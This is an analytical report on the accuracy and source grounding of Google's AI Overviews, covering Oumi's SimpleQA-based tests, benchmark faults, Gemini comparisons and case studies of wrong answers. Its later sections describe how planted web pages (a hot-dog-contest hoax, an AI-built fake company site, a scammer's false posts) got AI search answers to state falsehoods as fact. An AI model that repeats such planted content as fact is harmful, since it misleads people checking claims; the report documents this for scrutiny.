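The mistake, if it is one, doesn't affect the main finding. Ungrounded answers rose by 19 percentage points as a share of all answers and by 18 points as a share of correct ones. If the two rounds are treated as separate samples, the 18-point rise has a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence for this rise is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy on the same questions, because the rise was much larger.

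The small sample matters more than the denominator. The claim that Google's answers became less grounded rests on the 158 questions that passed Oumi's filter twice, because Webb gives no grounding figure for the whole October round.

### What can an unsupported claim be?

Some unsupported claims are false. Search Engine Land describes an overview that gave the correct age at death for Dick Drago, a former baseball pitcher, but the wrong date. For a question about Drago's age, that answer counts as accurate, so the accuracy score doesn't include the wrong date as an error, even though a reader could copy it.

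Other unsupported claims are true but missing from the sources, or can be inferred from the sources but are not stated there. If a page gives the years of a person's birth and death, an overview can include a likely age calculated from them, and a strict judge may still flag it. Webb's word "hallucinated" makes these harmless claims sound like inventions.

HallOumi++ could also mark a claim ungrounded because it received little of each page beyond the highlighted passage. If a link highlights a scientist's date of birth and the next paragraph names the town where they were born, an overview that gives both could be marked ungrounded, even though a reader who opened the link would quickly find the town.

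The missing text could account for a good part of the 33% of claims that failed. Xu and colleagues, whose checker had the full pages, found only 11% of claims unsupported. But they also used different searches, split the text into smaller claims and used a different AI judge, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the missing text. Oumi could measure its effect by running HallOumi++ again on the same overviews with the full pages.

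Nobody has published the proportions of false, true and inferred claims among those that Oumi's judge flagged. Looking up a random 200 of the flagged claims would be enough to estimate the share that was true to within about 7 percentage points. Without that figure, we can't tell from the test how much misinformation the ungrounded answers contained.

An ungrounded overview can still link to a page that confirms its main answer. The Decoder therefore went too far when it wrote that there is often "simply no way to verify an answer" from the source Google provides, though this may be true of some overviews. Even when the links don't help, the user can check the answer elsewhere.

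### Why did grounding get worse with Gemini 3?

It seems odd that Google's answers could become more accurate and less well supported at the same time. Google's own tests had found a similar pattern before Oumi's second round. Cheng and colleagues compared the Pro versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3:

| Google's test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from a supplied document | 74.2% | 69.0% |
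| Answering from training alone | 63.2% | 76.4% |
| Answering with a search tool | 63.9% | 83.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro was much better at finding answers and at recalling them, but about 5 points worse at keeping to a document. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the drop is probably real. But it is much smaller than the 18-point change in Oumi's comparison, and the tasks were different. Google's document test requires long responses, and a response also fails if it doesn't properly address the request. The test's two AI judges agreed with human raters on only 76% and 72% of 320 responses.

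#### More recall from training

One possible explanation, suggested by the middle row of the table, is that a model that learned more facts in training can add more details missing from the retrieved pages. Many of those details would be right, so accuracy could rise while the share of supported claims fell. In Google's own analysis, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search, according to the Miami Herald's reprint. It could presumably have answered many of Oumi's questions from training, whatever the search returned.

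Gemini 3 Pro also declined to answer fewer questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google's search test, 4.4% compared with 12.6%. If the version in Search behaved similarly, it may have added information missing from its sources where the older model would have declined to answer.

The evidence for this is indirect. Google tested the Pro models, while AI Overviews use a customized Gemini and probably ran on a lighter version at the time. Lighter models can score far lower on the recall test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 30.7%. Still, this explanation is the most convincing of the candidates because it accounts for both halves of Oumi's result.

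Webb suggests a related cause, that "thinking" models, which work through a problem in text before answering, hallucinate more often. Cheng and colleagues' results are mixed. OpenAI's o3, a thinking model, scored 36.2% on the document test, below the 45.6% of GPT-4.1, which doesn't think first. But GPT-5, which can think, scored 69.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a thinking model, did better than Gemini 3 Pro. The October overviews seem likely to have come from some version of Gemini 2.5. If so, a switch to a thinking model can't easily explain the change, though Google may have let the newer model think more.

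#### Longer answers

Longer answers alone could also explain the change. On the 158 shared questions, the fully supported share of correct answers fell from 58% to 40%. If each claim were as likely to be supported in February as in October, then by the formula above, answers would need about 70% more claims to produce that fall, for example three instead of 1.8.

That's a big increase, and Webb doesn't report how many claims the October answers contained. The closest evidence is the number of sources per overview. Deda (2026), in *Gemini 3 impact on AI Overviews*, tracked 100,000 search terms for SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing tools. The average number of sources rose 32%, from 11.55 in January, before the switch to Gemini 3, to 15.22 in February.

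If the number of claims grew by the same 32%, the fully supported share would fall from 58% to about 49%, accounting for half of the drop. But an overview can gain sources without gaining claims, and extra sources should make each claim easier to support. Longer answers could therefore explain part of the drop, but there is no direct evidence that they did. Oumi has both sets of answers and could check by counting the claims.

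#### Links added afterwards

Some links might also offer only loose support because Google matches them to the text after writing it. A Google patent, *Generative summaries for search results*, describes a system in which a language model writes a summary first. The system then checks whether a document can verify a portion of the summary and, if so, adds a link to that portion. The patent calls this "selectively linkifying" because some portions may have no link.

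Under this design, an overview could contain a sentence that no displayed page supports, and the lack of a link would indicate that. Oumi's test would still count the sentence against the overview. The patent shows only that Google considered this design, since companies patent many designs they never use. Google's guides for website owners mention both retrieving pages before writing and finding more during it, so the two methods may well operate together.

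Late linking would help explain why so many claims lacked support in both rounds. It would explain the rise only if something about the linking also changed between October and February, and there is some evidence that it did. Deda found that a bug removed the sources from many overviews when Gemini 3 became the default model on January 27. The share of overviews with no sources jumped from 0.11% to 10.63%, then settled at 1.27% after Google fixed the problem in early February. More than 40% of the websites cited before the switch no longer appeared in any overview, although the most-cited sites barely changed.

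Webb doesn't say on which days in February Oumi collected its answers. Overviews with no sources probably never entered the sample, since Oumi would have had nothing to check them against. But if a bug removed only some of an overview's links, the claims that depended on those links would look unsupported. Deda doesn't report whether this happened. If it did, part of the rise would be due to a temporary fault in how Google displayed its sources rather than to the way Gemini 3 writes.

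### Does a loose link matter if the answer is right?

Oumi knew which overviews were wrong because it had an answer key. People searching have only the overview, its links and whatever else they are willing to look up. This is why Manos Koukoumidis of Oumi objects to correct answers that readers can't check.

The opposing view is that a correct answer does little harm if the linked page doesn't fully support it, since the reader already has the answer. How much the missing support matters also depends on the purpose of the links. Google's earlier guide described overviews as a "jumping off point" for exploring links and learning more, and a page can be good further reading without containing every fact in the summary. But the current guide promises links to pages that "support the information in the response", and an unsupported claim doesn't meet that promise.

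Webb's figures give some support to the view that loose links are fairly harmless. About 88% of the unsupported claims were in overviews that answered the question correctly, compared with 94% of the supported claims. An unsupported claim should therefore make a reader only slightly more suspicious of the main answer. These percentages come from rounded figures. They also cover all claims, so readers may have more reason for doubt when the sources don't back the answer itself.

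Checking the links is a poor way to catch errors, because grounding was loose in both right and wrong answers. Even in the overviews that got the answer wrong, the sources supported about half of the claims. A reader who clicked through and found one of those claims confirmed might reasonably trust the overview, although its main answer was false.

Links that don't quite match an overview may still make it more persuasive. Ortiz argues that footnotes make AI answers feel more believable, and they can do so even if the reader never opens them. This seems a more serious problem than the inconvenience of a poor match, especially for questions about medicine or money, where a wrong detail beside a right answer could be harmful. Pratik Verma of Okahu told the Times that people should never trust one source and should always compare it with another. Following that advice helps however loose the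 links are, but it means doing much of the search that the overview was supposed to save.

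## Is SimpleQA a fair test of Google Search?

Oumi took all its questions from SimpleQA. Google objected that SimpleQA's answer key contains mistakes and that its questions are artificial. Ned Adriance says in the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". A Google spokesperson later told Ortiz that SimpleQA was "an old benchmark that is known for being full of errors". Google also complained that one AI graded another, but that complaint would apply to any set of questions.

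### How OpenAI built the questions

Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA to measure whether language models get short facts right, and whether they admit it when they don't know. People OpenAI calls "AI trainers" wrote the questions. Each question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, was supported by a web page, and was available by the end of 2023. Writers also had to be specific, asking "which city" instead of "where". One question asks which American TV station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). Another asks for the day, month and year that Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold (October 23, 2018).

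To make the test hard, OpenAI showed each question writer how four of its own models answered their question. If all four were right, the writer had to write a different question. The models were mostly versions of GPT-4, though OpenAI later replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier.

A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two disagreed, or if the second trainer thought the answer was disputable or likely to change. The trainers' sources also had to include at least two different websites.

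SimpleQA has a separate "not attempted" grade because OpenAI considers admitting ignorance better than giving a wrong answer. When SimpleQA came out, the best model that Wei and colleagues tried, o1-preview, got 42.7% of the questions right and 48.1% wrong, and didn't attempt the rest.

AI developers mainly use SimpleQA to test what a model remembers from training, whereas Oumi typed the questions into a search engine. The questions are well suited to testing a search engine in one respect, because trainers had found every answer on the web. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so Google's index very probably contained most of the answers.

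### How many answers in the key are wrong?

OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. It had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, and 41 of those answers actually differed from the answer key. In 13 cases the third trainer had made a mistake, such as giving only the year when the question also asked for the month. In the other 28, there was a problem with the question or the answer in the key.

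Many of these problems were ambiguities. History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question about the year has two right answers. The 3% could be an underestimate, because this check would miss a mistake that all three trainers copied from the same page.

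Suppose Oumi grades 1,000 overviews, marks 910 correct and 90 incorrect, and 30 of the questions are faulty. The true accuracy depends on what the overviews said in those 30 cases:

| Answers to the 30 faulty questions | How the judge marked them | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All right, but different from the key | 30 incorrect | 94% |
| All defensible, but only half match the key | 15 incorrect, 15 correct | 92.5% |
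| All repeat a mistake in the key | 30 correct | 88% |

The bottom row could be right, because Google and the trainers may have relied on the same Wikipedia page. But the faults that Wei and colleagues describe mostly allow a second good answer, so the middle row is probably closest to the truth. The true accuracy on these questions is therefore probably a percentage point or two above the measured 91%.

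"Full of errors" is an exaggeration if 3% of the answers in the key are wrong. Still, those errors matter more for Google now than they did for the models of 2024. Only 9% of the overviews failed, so errors in the key could account for up to a third of the failures. They hardly affected the score of a 2024 model that got 60% of the questions wrong. Someone could look up the 137 failed answers in a few days and replace this estimate with a count.

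The key has almost no bearing on the grounding result, which would stand even if the key were much worse.

### What did Google's cleaned-up version change?

Google released SimpleQA Verified in September 2025. Haas and colleagues cut the set to 1,000 questions in stages, and reported how Gemini 2.5 Pro scored after each one:

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
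| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove very similar questions | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI use | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range of values for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely declines to answer, so its score is nearly the same as its accuracy on all questions.

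Google removed most of the questions for reasons other than errors. Many were repetitive, including 119 about the founding of different Colombian municipalities. Others relied on websites whose publishers had limited how AI companies could use their content.

Haas and colleagues don't say how many of SimpleQA's answers they found to be wrong. The nearest figure is the 145 questions they removed because of conflicting sources, 12% of the 1,218 they had at that point. That count includes ambiguous questions as well as ones with wrong answers, and it leaves out questions that Google kept after correcting the answer.

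The 12% figure probably overstates the share of faulty questions in the full set. At earlier stages, Google had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. This tends to select faulty questions, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. If 12% of Oumi's questions were faulty, the true accuracy could in principle be anywhere from 79% to 97%.

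Google also changed how the judge marks numbers. SimpleQA's answer key gives Edinburgh Castle's visitor count for 2018 as 2,111,578. The original judge marked one model's answer of 2,111,532 incorrect. Under the new rules, the judge accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. About 15% of SimpleQA's answers are numbers, so overviews could have lost some marks for near misses like this if GPT-5 applied the original standard.

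### Would the cleaned-up version have given a different result?

According to Webb, a Google spokesperson who criticised Oumi's findings said that Google prefers SimpleQA Verified. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA Verified and the original SimpleQA differ by no more than about 3 percentage points. Google's own figures support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.5 points higher on SimpleQA Verified than on the original, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.4 points lower and Flash-Lite scored 0.4 points lower. The largest gap in the comparison was 4.4 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.

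But similar scores don't mean that the errors are harmless. As the table shows, removing conflicting sources and accepting ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.4 points. Google then removed the easiest questions to keep the test challenging, which lowered the score by 2.8 points and partly offset the gain.

The models in the comparison were also tested without search. When the answer key is wrong, a model loses a mark only if it answers the question correctly. This happens far more often with a system that is right over 90% of the time than with one that is right 55% of the time. So although Webb's reply is accurate, it doesn't establish how AI Overviews would have scored on the cleaner set.

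SimpleQA Verified isn't really designed for testing a search product either. Haas and colleagues write that models with tools such as search get "near perfect" results on it, though they don't give a figure, so it should be used only to test a model's memory. If the figure is close to 100%, either the answer key and the judges caused many of the failures in Oumi's test, or AI Overviews are less accurate than Google's models can be with a search tool. The second seems quite plausible, since Google has to produce overviews quickly and cheaply for a vast number of searches.

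Google's complaint that the benchmark is old doesn't help its case much. SimpleQA's questions and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them, which would make those models look more accurate than they are. The research group Epoch AI names one model it suspects of this, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, in *SimpleQA Verified*, a page about its own runs of the test.

OpenAI's authorship also seems unlikely to have put Google at a disadvantage. OpenAI selected the questions to be hard for its own models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5 on both sets.

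### Are the questions like real searches?

Google has a stronger argument when it says that people don't search for these things. Few users will ever want to know whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Everyday factual questions, such as a film star's age or the capital of a country, should be easier, so using questions chosen for their difficulty probably makes Google look worse.

The effect may be fairly small, though, because OpenAI chose questions that its models struggled to answer from memory, and a search engine can look up the answers. An obscure fact with its own Wikipedia page can be easier to find than a common one buried among advertisements and copied articles.

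In other ways, SimpleQA is easier than everyday searching. Its rules exclude questions whose answers may change, such as those about news, prices, opening hours and who holds an office today. They would have excluded the question about Hulk Hogan, who died in 2025, after the cutoff. Requests for advice rarely have the single indisputable answer that SimpleQA requires, and neither do many questions about health, law or politics. Google's AI has to weigh conflicting pages when it writes an overview on a disputed matter, whereas OpenAI removed questions on which its two trainers disagreed.

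The wording of SimpleQA's questions also makes them easier to answer, because they specify exactly what answer is needed, down to the unit or level of detail. One of Google's FACTS tests uses questions based on what many users have shown interest in. Cheng and colleagues give "kevin abstract hometown" and "cristian mijares record" as examples. The second could mean a boxer's wins and losses or something else, so the system has to guess what the user meant.

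The overall accuracy of AI Overviews depends on the mix of searches, as an invented example shows. Suppose overviews are right 98% of the time on common facts, 91% on obscure facts and 80% on everything else. If those make up 60%, 10% and 30% of the searches that produce an overview, overall accuracy is about 92%. If common facts make up only 30% and everything else makes up 60%, it falls to about 87%. Only Google knows the real mix, so the test's 91% can't be converted into an accuracy rate for all AI Overviews. Audits that use real searches can get closer to that rate.

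Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon told Ortiz that Google's point about representativeness was "somewhat valid". He added that outside evaluations are still crucial, because a company has a conflict of interest when it tests its own product. This seems fair. SimpleQA measures one fairly narrow skill, but people would expect a search engine to have it.

Google also made some of the same choices as OpenAI when it built its own question set based on user interest. Because popular topics tend to be easy, Cheng and colleagues chose the least common topics that qualified, then kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed to answer. The set includes a question about who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. It is hard to build a test that is both typical of what people search for and difficult enough to separate good models from very good ones.

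### Where does the 28% figure come from?

The Times cited the 28% error rate from Google's own analysis of Gemini 3 as similar to Oumi's results. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews: Analysis Suggests 600 Million Inaccurate Daily Answers* repeated the number as a share of "queries", which makes it sound like an error rate for searches.

The Times didn't name the analysis, but the 28% figure matches a result in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (December 2025). Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, leaving 27.9%. If that is the source, the 28% is for a model answering difficult questions from memory. AI Overviews give the model retrieved pages to work from, and the Times did include Google's statement that they are more accurate than Gemini on its own.

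Some of the 27.9% may also be questions that Gemini didn't answer. Epoch AI found that the slightly newer Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified. If Gemini 3 Pro was similar, about 26% of its responses were wrong.

This correction is small for Gemini but would be large for some other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, so subtracting its accuracy from 100% would greatly overstate how often it misinforms people. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models to guess, which cut the average share of unanswered questions from 15% to under 1% among the models it retested.

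Like the Times, Google DeepMind counted unanswered questions as errors when it announced that Gemini 3 Pro had a 55% lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Search, the part of FACTS that gives models a search tool. The published scores yield 55% only if unanswered questions count as errors; otherwise, the reduction is about 50%.

If the 28% error rate was measured without search, AI Overviews look fairly good by comparison. Oumi found that about 9% of them were wrong on similar questions, which suggests that retrieval prevents roughly two-thirds of the errors. The comparison is loose because SimpleQA Verified keeps the harder questions and AI Overviews may use a weaker model than Gemini 3 Pro.

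### How does Gemini do with search?

FACTS Search is a better comparison for AI Overviews than any test without search. Three people checked the answers to its 1,884 questions for correctness and uniqueness. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on 11.8% of the questions it answered, compared with 23.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The questions behind the 11.8% are much harder than those behind Oumi's 9%, though the two figures look close. One requires the model to identify three Olympic boxers from clues about their fights and nationalities, then add up their birth years. People wrote 328 of the questions and were told to avoid any that a user could answer in one step from the first page of results. For another group of 268, Google discarded every question that Gemini could already answer with ordinary web search.

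FACTS Search also doesn't use Google Search. To treat competing models equally, Google gave them all the same search tool, from the rival search engine Brave. Gemini 3 Pro ran an average of 3.4 searches per question. Its score therefore measures how well the model uses a search engine, and doesn't reflect how Google ranks pages or decides when to show an overview.

Scores for a newer model were only slightly higher. In a newsletter that tracks AI leaderboards, Doroshenko reported results for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro in March 2026:

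| Test | Search tool | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | None | 54.5% | 72.1% | n/a |
| FACTS questions based on user interest | None | 63.2% | 76.4% | 78.9% |
| FACTS Search | Brave | 63.9% | 83.8% | 85.6% |

Google has since emphasized these tests less in the documents it publishes with new models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), from February, lists neither SimpleQA Verified nor FACTS. It does include BrowseComp, a test of multi-step web search, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9%, up from 59.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, also omits both factuality tests and mostly covers coding, office work and science. By October, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* included Gemini 4 Argon, so even the March scores describe an earlier generation of models.

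## Where do the wrong answers come from?

Oumi found 137 wrong answers among the 1,609 overviews it graded in February 2026, but nobody has published a breakdown of what caused them. The evidence about causes comes from individual cases that users, reporters and investigators noticed. People mostly share the strangest or most harmful mistakes, so these cases can show how an overview goes wrong but not how common each cause is.

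### Sources that disagree

When did Bob Marley's home in Kingston become a museum? Google's AI Overview gave 1987. The museum opened on May 11, 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported it the next day. The overview had three links, and The Star's reprint of the Times article describes what was on each page:

- A Facebook page belonging to Marley's daughter Cedella had photos from a visit to the museum, but nothing about when it opened.
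- A travel blog called Adventures From Elle gave inexact information about the opening.
- Wikipedia's page on the museum gave both 1986 and 1987 as the founding year.

The wrong year probably came from Wikipedia. A careful researcher who noticed the contradiction would look for a better source, such as a newspaper from that week. The overview instead gave one of the two years as a fact. Telling the reader that the sources disagreed would have been more useful, although it might not have scored any better on Oumi's test. Under SimpleQA's standard instructions, "1986 or 1987" would probably count as incorrect too.

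### Are Facebook and Reddit to blame?

Facebook was the second most cited site among the 5,380 sources in Oumi's analysis, and Reddit was fourth. Accurate overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time, and inaccurate ones cited it 7% of the time. That gap is too small to show that Facebook links cause errors.

If the percentages are shares of the overviews graded in February, about 74 of the 1,472 correct overviews cited Facebook, as did about 10 of the 137 wrong ones. At the same rate as the correct overviews, about 7 of the wrong ones would have cited it. The gap is therefore roughly three overviews, and its margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points. If the percentages are shares of links instead, the margin is at least 2.4 points, which is still larger than the gap.

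Even a clear gap in a much bigger sample wouldn't prove that Facebook caused the wrong answers. Google may cite Facebook mainly when little else on the web covers a subject, such as a village festival or a small museum. Those questions would be hard to answer whatever Google cited. Google could test this by removing the Facebook pages, answering the same questions again and counting how many answers changed from wrong to right.

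The Marley overview, for example, counts as a wrong answer that cited Facebook, but Cedella Marley's post can't have supplied the wrong year because it didn't mention a year. The site's name is also a poor guide to the page's quality, since Facebook hosts official announcements as well as rumours. Some other audits have rated the quality of sources directly.

The Decoder suggests that Google may have an incentive to favour sites that are less likely to sue over the use of their content. That's possible, but the citation counts don't show whether it's true.

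### The right page with the wrong answer

In another case, Google found the right page. The question was what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview linked to the organisation's website, which listed him among 165 inductees since 1998, but the overview stated that there was no record of his induction. A reader who opened the link could have found the mistake, whereas the links about the Marley museum would have left them unsure.

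The Decoder describes a similar example from the Times, about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found a suitable tourism website, but the overview named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

### News that the answer missed

The overview that denied Hulk Hogan's death seems to have been wrong because Google was slow to take in the news. Stephen Punwasi had searched only because a story said Hogan's wife might sue over his death.

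Slow indexing is an unlikely explanation, though. Hogan died in July 2025 and Punwasi searched late that year, so Google had months to collect the reports. The ordinary search results, which included the Daily Mail article, reflected his death, but the written answer didn't. The model may have relied on what it learned in training, which probably ended before Hogan died. Or the system may have given it older pages, perhaps including denials of an earlier rumour.

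In both the Hogan and Yo-Yo Ma overviews, a failure to find something became a claim that it didn't exist. A single page can confirm that a musician joined a hall of fame, but it can't show that no record of it exists anywhere. Answering "The pages I found don't mention this" would have been much safer in both cases.

### Why would a model contradict the page it was given?

A model that retrieves text can still draw on what it learned in training, which researchers call "parametric" knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters. When this knowledge conflicts with the retrieved text, the model has to use one or the other, usually without an explicit step for choosing between them.

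*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes this as a contest between two scores. One measures the pull of the retrieved text, *s*(text), and the other measures the pull of the model's memory, *s*(memory). Researchers can estimate them by running the model on the same question with and without the text. The result depends on the difference:

Δ = *s*(text) − *s*(memory)

The answer follows the text if Δ is positive and memory if it is negative. When the two scores are close, a small change in the order of the passages or the layout of the prompt can reverse the outcome. This could be one reason the same search can produce a right answer and then a wrong one seconds later.

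#### Memory overrides the text

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates an internal representation and passes it on. Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) found in *CoRect* that certain late layers overwrite information from the retrieved text with memorized facts, so a model can take in the right answer from a page and lose it before writing its response.

To find those layers, they compared the scores the model gave to possible next words with and without the retrieved text. They then corrected the model's internal representations to preserve evidence from the text. This made the model more faithful to its sources in tests of question answering and summarising.

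The Goldsboro error fits this explanation fairly well. The Neuse is the larger river and also runs past the city, so the two names probably appeared together often in the training data. The Hogan error fits too, since almost everything written about Hogan before July 2025 describes a living person. The Yo-Yo Ma error is harder to explain this way, because the training data is unlikely to have included a claim that he had never been inducted.

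#### The model sees only part of the page

The Yo-Yo Ma error more likely occurred because the model received only part of the list. Retrieval systems commonly split pages into passages and give the model the few that seem most relevant. If the passage stopped before his name, the model would have had no evidence of his induction, even though the linked page listed him.

Only Google can check whether Yo-Yo Ma's name was in the passage. If it was, the model misread the text. If it wasn't, retrieval failed, and a better model might have made the same mistake.

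#### Several sources become one answer

An overview also combines material from several pages, which creates errors that no single page contains. In a hypothetical example, one page says that a family bought a house in 1979, and another says that the house opened as a museum in 1983. A summary saying that the museum opened in 1979 would be wrong, although both pages are right.

Wrong answers can also come from the model's memory. According to *FaithfulRAG* (2025), models sometimes ignore the retrieved text and sometimes blend it inconsistently with what they learned in training. A reader can't tell which parts of the answer came from the retrieved text and which came from memory.

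#### Why not make the model follow the text?

One possible fix is to force the model to stick to the retrieved pages. *FaithfulRAG* found that existing methods for doing this suppress the model's own knowledge, which makes it more likely to misinterpret the text. Background knowledge helps a model understand a page.

Strictly following the retrieved text also works only if that text is correct and relevant. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) points out that retrieved text can be correct, wrong, self-conflicting or irrelevant. The hall of fame's list was correct, Wikipedia's page on the Marley museum contradicted itself, and Cedella Marley's photos were irrelevant to the question about the date. The paper's method, TRACE, trains the model to decide which source to use as it writes the answer.

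This seems a better aim than always trusting either the text or memory, but it helps much less when the text is false and the model knows nothing about the subject. An invented page can still be coherent, and *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that models sometimes favour coherent text and sometimes favour memory.

### A hot-dog championship that never happened

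Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, showed this with a hoax after Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing agency Amsive, told him that people were manipulating AI answers. He published an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. It described a made-up South Dakota championship and ranked Germain first of ten. The others included invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to take part.

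Within a day, Google was naming Germain as the best of about half a dozen hot-dog-eating journalists and citing the invented victory. ChatGPT repeated the story too. Unlike the Yo-Yo Ma answer, Google's answer stayed close to its source, so it could have passed Oumi's grounding check despite being completely false. The accuracy test could not have measured this kind of error either, because SimpleQA contains only questions with settled answers.

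In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described a second invented article, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched for the topic during the conversation, the AI Overview named two of the imaginary officers and described their routines.

A copycat attempt failed, however. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article claiming victory in a later contest, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. Germain couldn't remember whether this was on Google or ChatGPT. He thought the attempt failed mainly because many other pages repeated his claim by then. One was a BBC article in which he explained that the claim was false, so if he's right, exposing the hoax helped keep it in the answers.

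Germain also told Scientific American about more serious examples. Some answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online, and some financial answers drew on sponsored content. He didn't say how many he had found, but such answers could lead people to lose money or make poor decisions about their health.

### The company with imaginary executives

In July 2026, ProPublica described a false website that nobody has claimed as a joke. Its reporters were investigating John Calce, a Texas businessman, when they looked up Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a company he had incorporated. The company's website described more than 850 employees and six oil storage hubs around the world. The reporters worried that they had missed a major business.

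The reporters could find no trace of the executives they looked up. The phone numbers didn't work, and other pages listed the Texas numbers under businesses such as a baklava caterer and a taxi service. The site's code still contained a message inviting its maker to request a missing feature in the "next prompt", and the reporters traced the site to a company that offers an AI website builder. The company is legally registered, but everything on the site appears to be fictional.

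Google's AI Overview described the business as if it were real. The reporters also searched for an award the website claimed the company had won. The overview for that search listed the company among the award's recent recipients and mentioned its "rapid expansion".

The result of the second search was arguably more harmful because the search was about the award rather than the company. Someone checking the company's record could have taken the result as independent confirmation, although the claim presumably came from the same website. An AI tool had apparently helped write the false pages, and Google's AI then presented their contents as fact.

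The web host suspended the site after ProPublica asked about it. A lawyer for Calce's refinery business had separately written to the host to say the business had no connection with the site. ProPublica couldn't establish who made the site or why.

### The man who said he played for the 49ers

In the case with the largest losses, Daejon Love and Taylor Chan allegedly took about $1.3 million from women for investments that didn't exist, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon's *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (2026). The FBI has identified 26 victims. Officers arrested both men on August 24, 2026, and the charges remain accusations unless a court convicts them.

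Prosecutors say Love often posed as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, in person and on social media. *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026) reports that the team and the league told investigators that neither had ever employed Love.

Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up online. According to an FBI affidavit quoted in *How AI search aided scam from phony NFL player, fake financial advisor* (Cohen, 2026), search engines and AI "occasionally" described Love as a genuine player because of his false posts. Investigators saw the same thing when they searched for his name in January 2026.

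Love also seems to have used the mistake as evidence. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) describes an Instagram post in which Love shared an AI Overview calling him a 49ers wide receiver. Revolt, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that he told viewers, "That's not me, that's Google."

It's unclear how much the overviews contributed to the losses. The alleged scheme began in February 2022, more than two years before Google launched AI Overviews across the United States. The quoted part of the affidavit also groups search engines with AI, so some women may have seen only ordinary results. A screenshot from January 2026 shows a link to the team's official roster among links to Love's own profiles, so a better source was available on the same page.

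Still, a wrong overview is especially harmful here, because the women were searching to check a story they had begun to doubt. Michael Barrasso, whose company sells a tool to help financial advisers appear in AI answers, told Cohen that AI search checks "whether enough sources agree", not whether something is true. Much of the apparent agreement here came from one man's accounts.

### Does Google's defence hold up?

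Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times, in response to manipulation concerns, that AI features use the same protections that "block the overwhelming majority of spam" from search results. He also said that most of the examples were "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do".

The second reply is fair for the hot-dog hoax. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's trend data for the topic was a flat line. Few people probably wonder about hula-hooping traffic police either.

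It doesn't fit the two cases that became public after Adriance's statement well. Looking up a new partner's job or an unfamiliar company is ordinary. Few people will search for any particular small company, but those who do may be about to send it money. In a more careful reply to ProPublica, Google called the search terms "uncommon" and said there might not be high-quality information matching them.

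That reply raises a different problem, because Google says in its own explainer that it tries not to show overviews where the web has little good material, and these searches seem to be such cases. Showing only links would have let users see that the claims came from the company's own website. Small but genuine businesses would get fewer overviews, but that seems a worthwhile tradeoff when the only source is the business itself.

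The claim about spam is harder to test because Google gave no figure for how much gets through. Some evidence suggests that its protections have an effect. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that overviews now cite fewer of the lists in which a company ranks itself first. Of the AI answers that did use such lists, 83% left out the company that had ranked itself first. A manipulative page can therefore get a link without getting its message into the answer.

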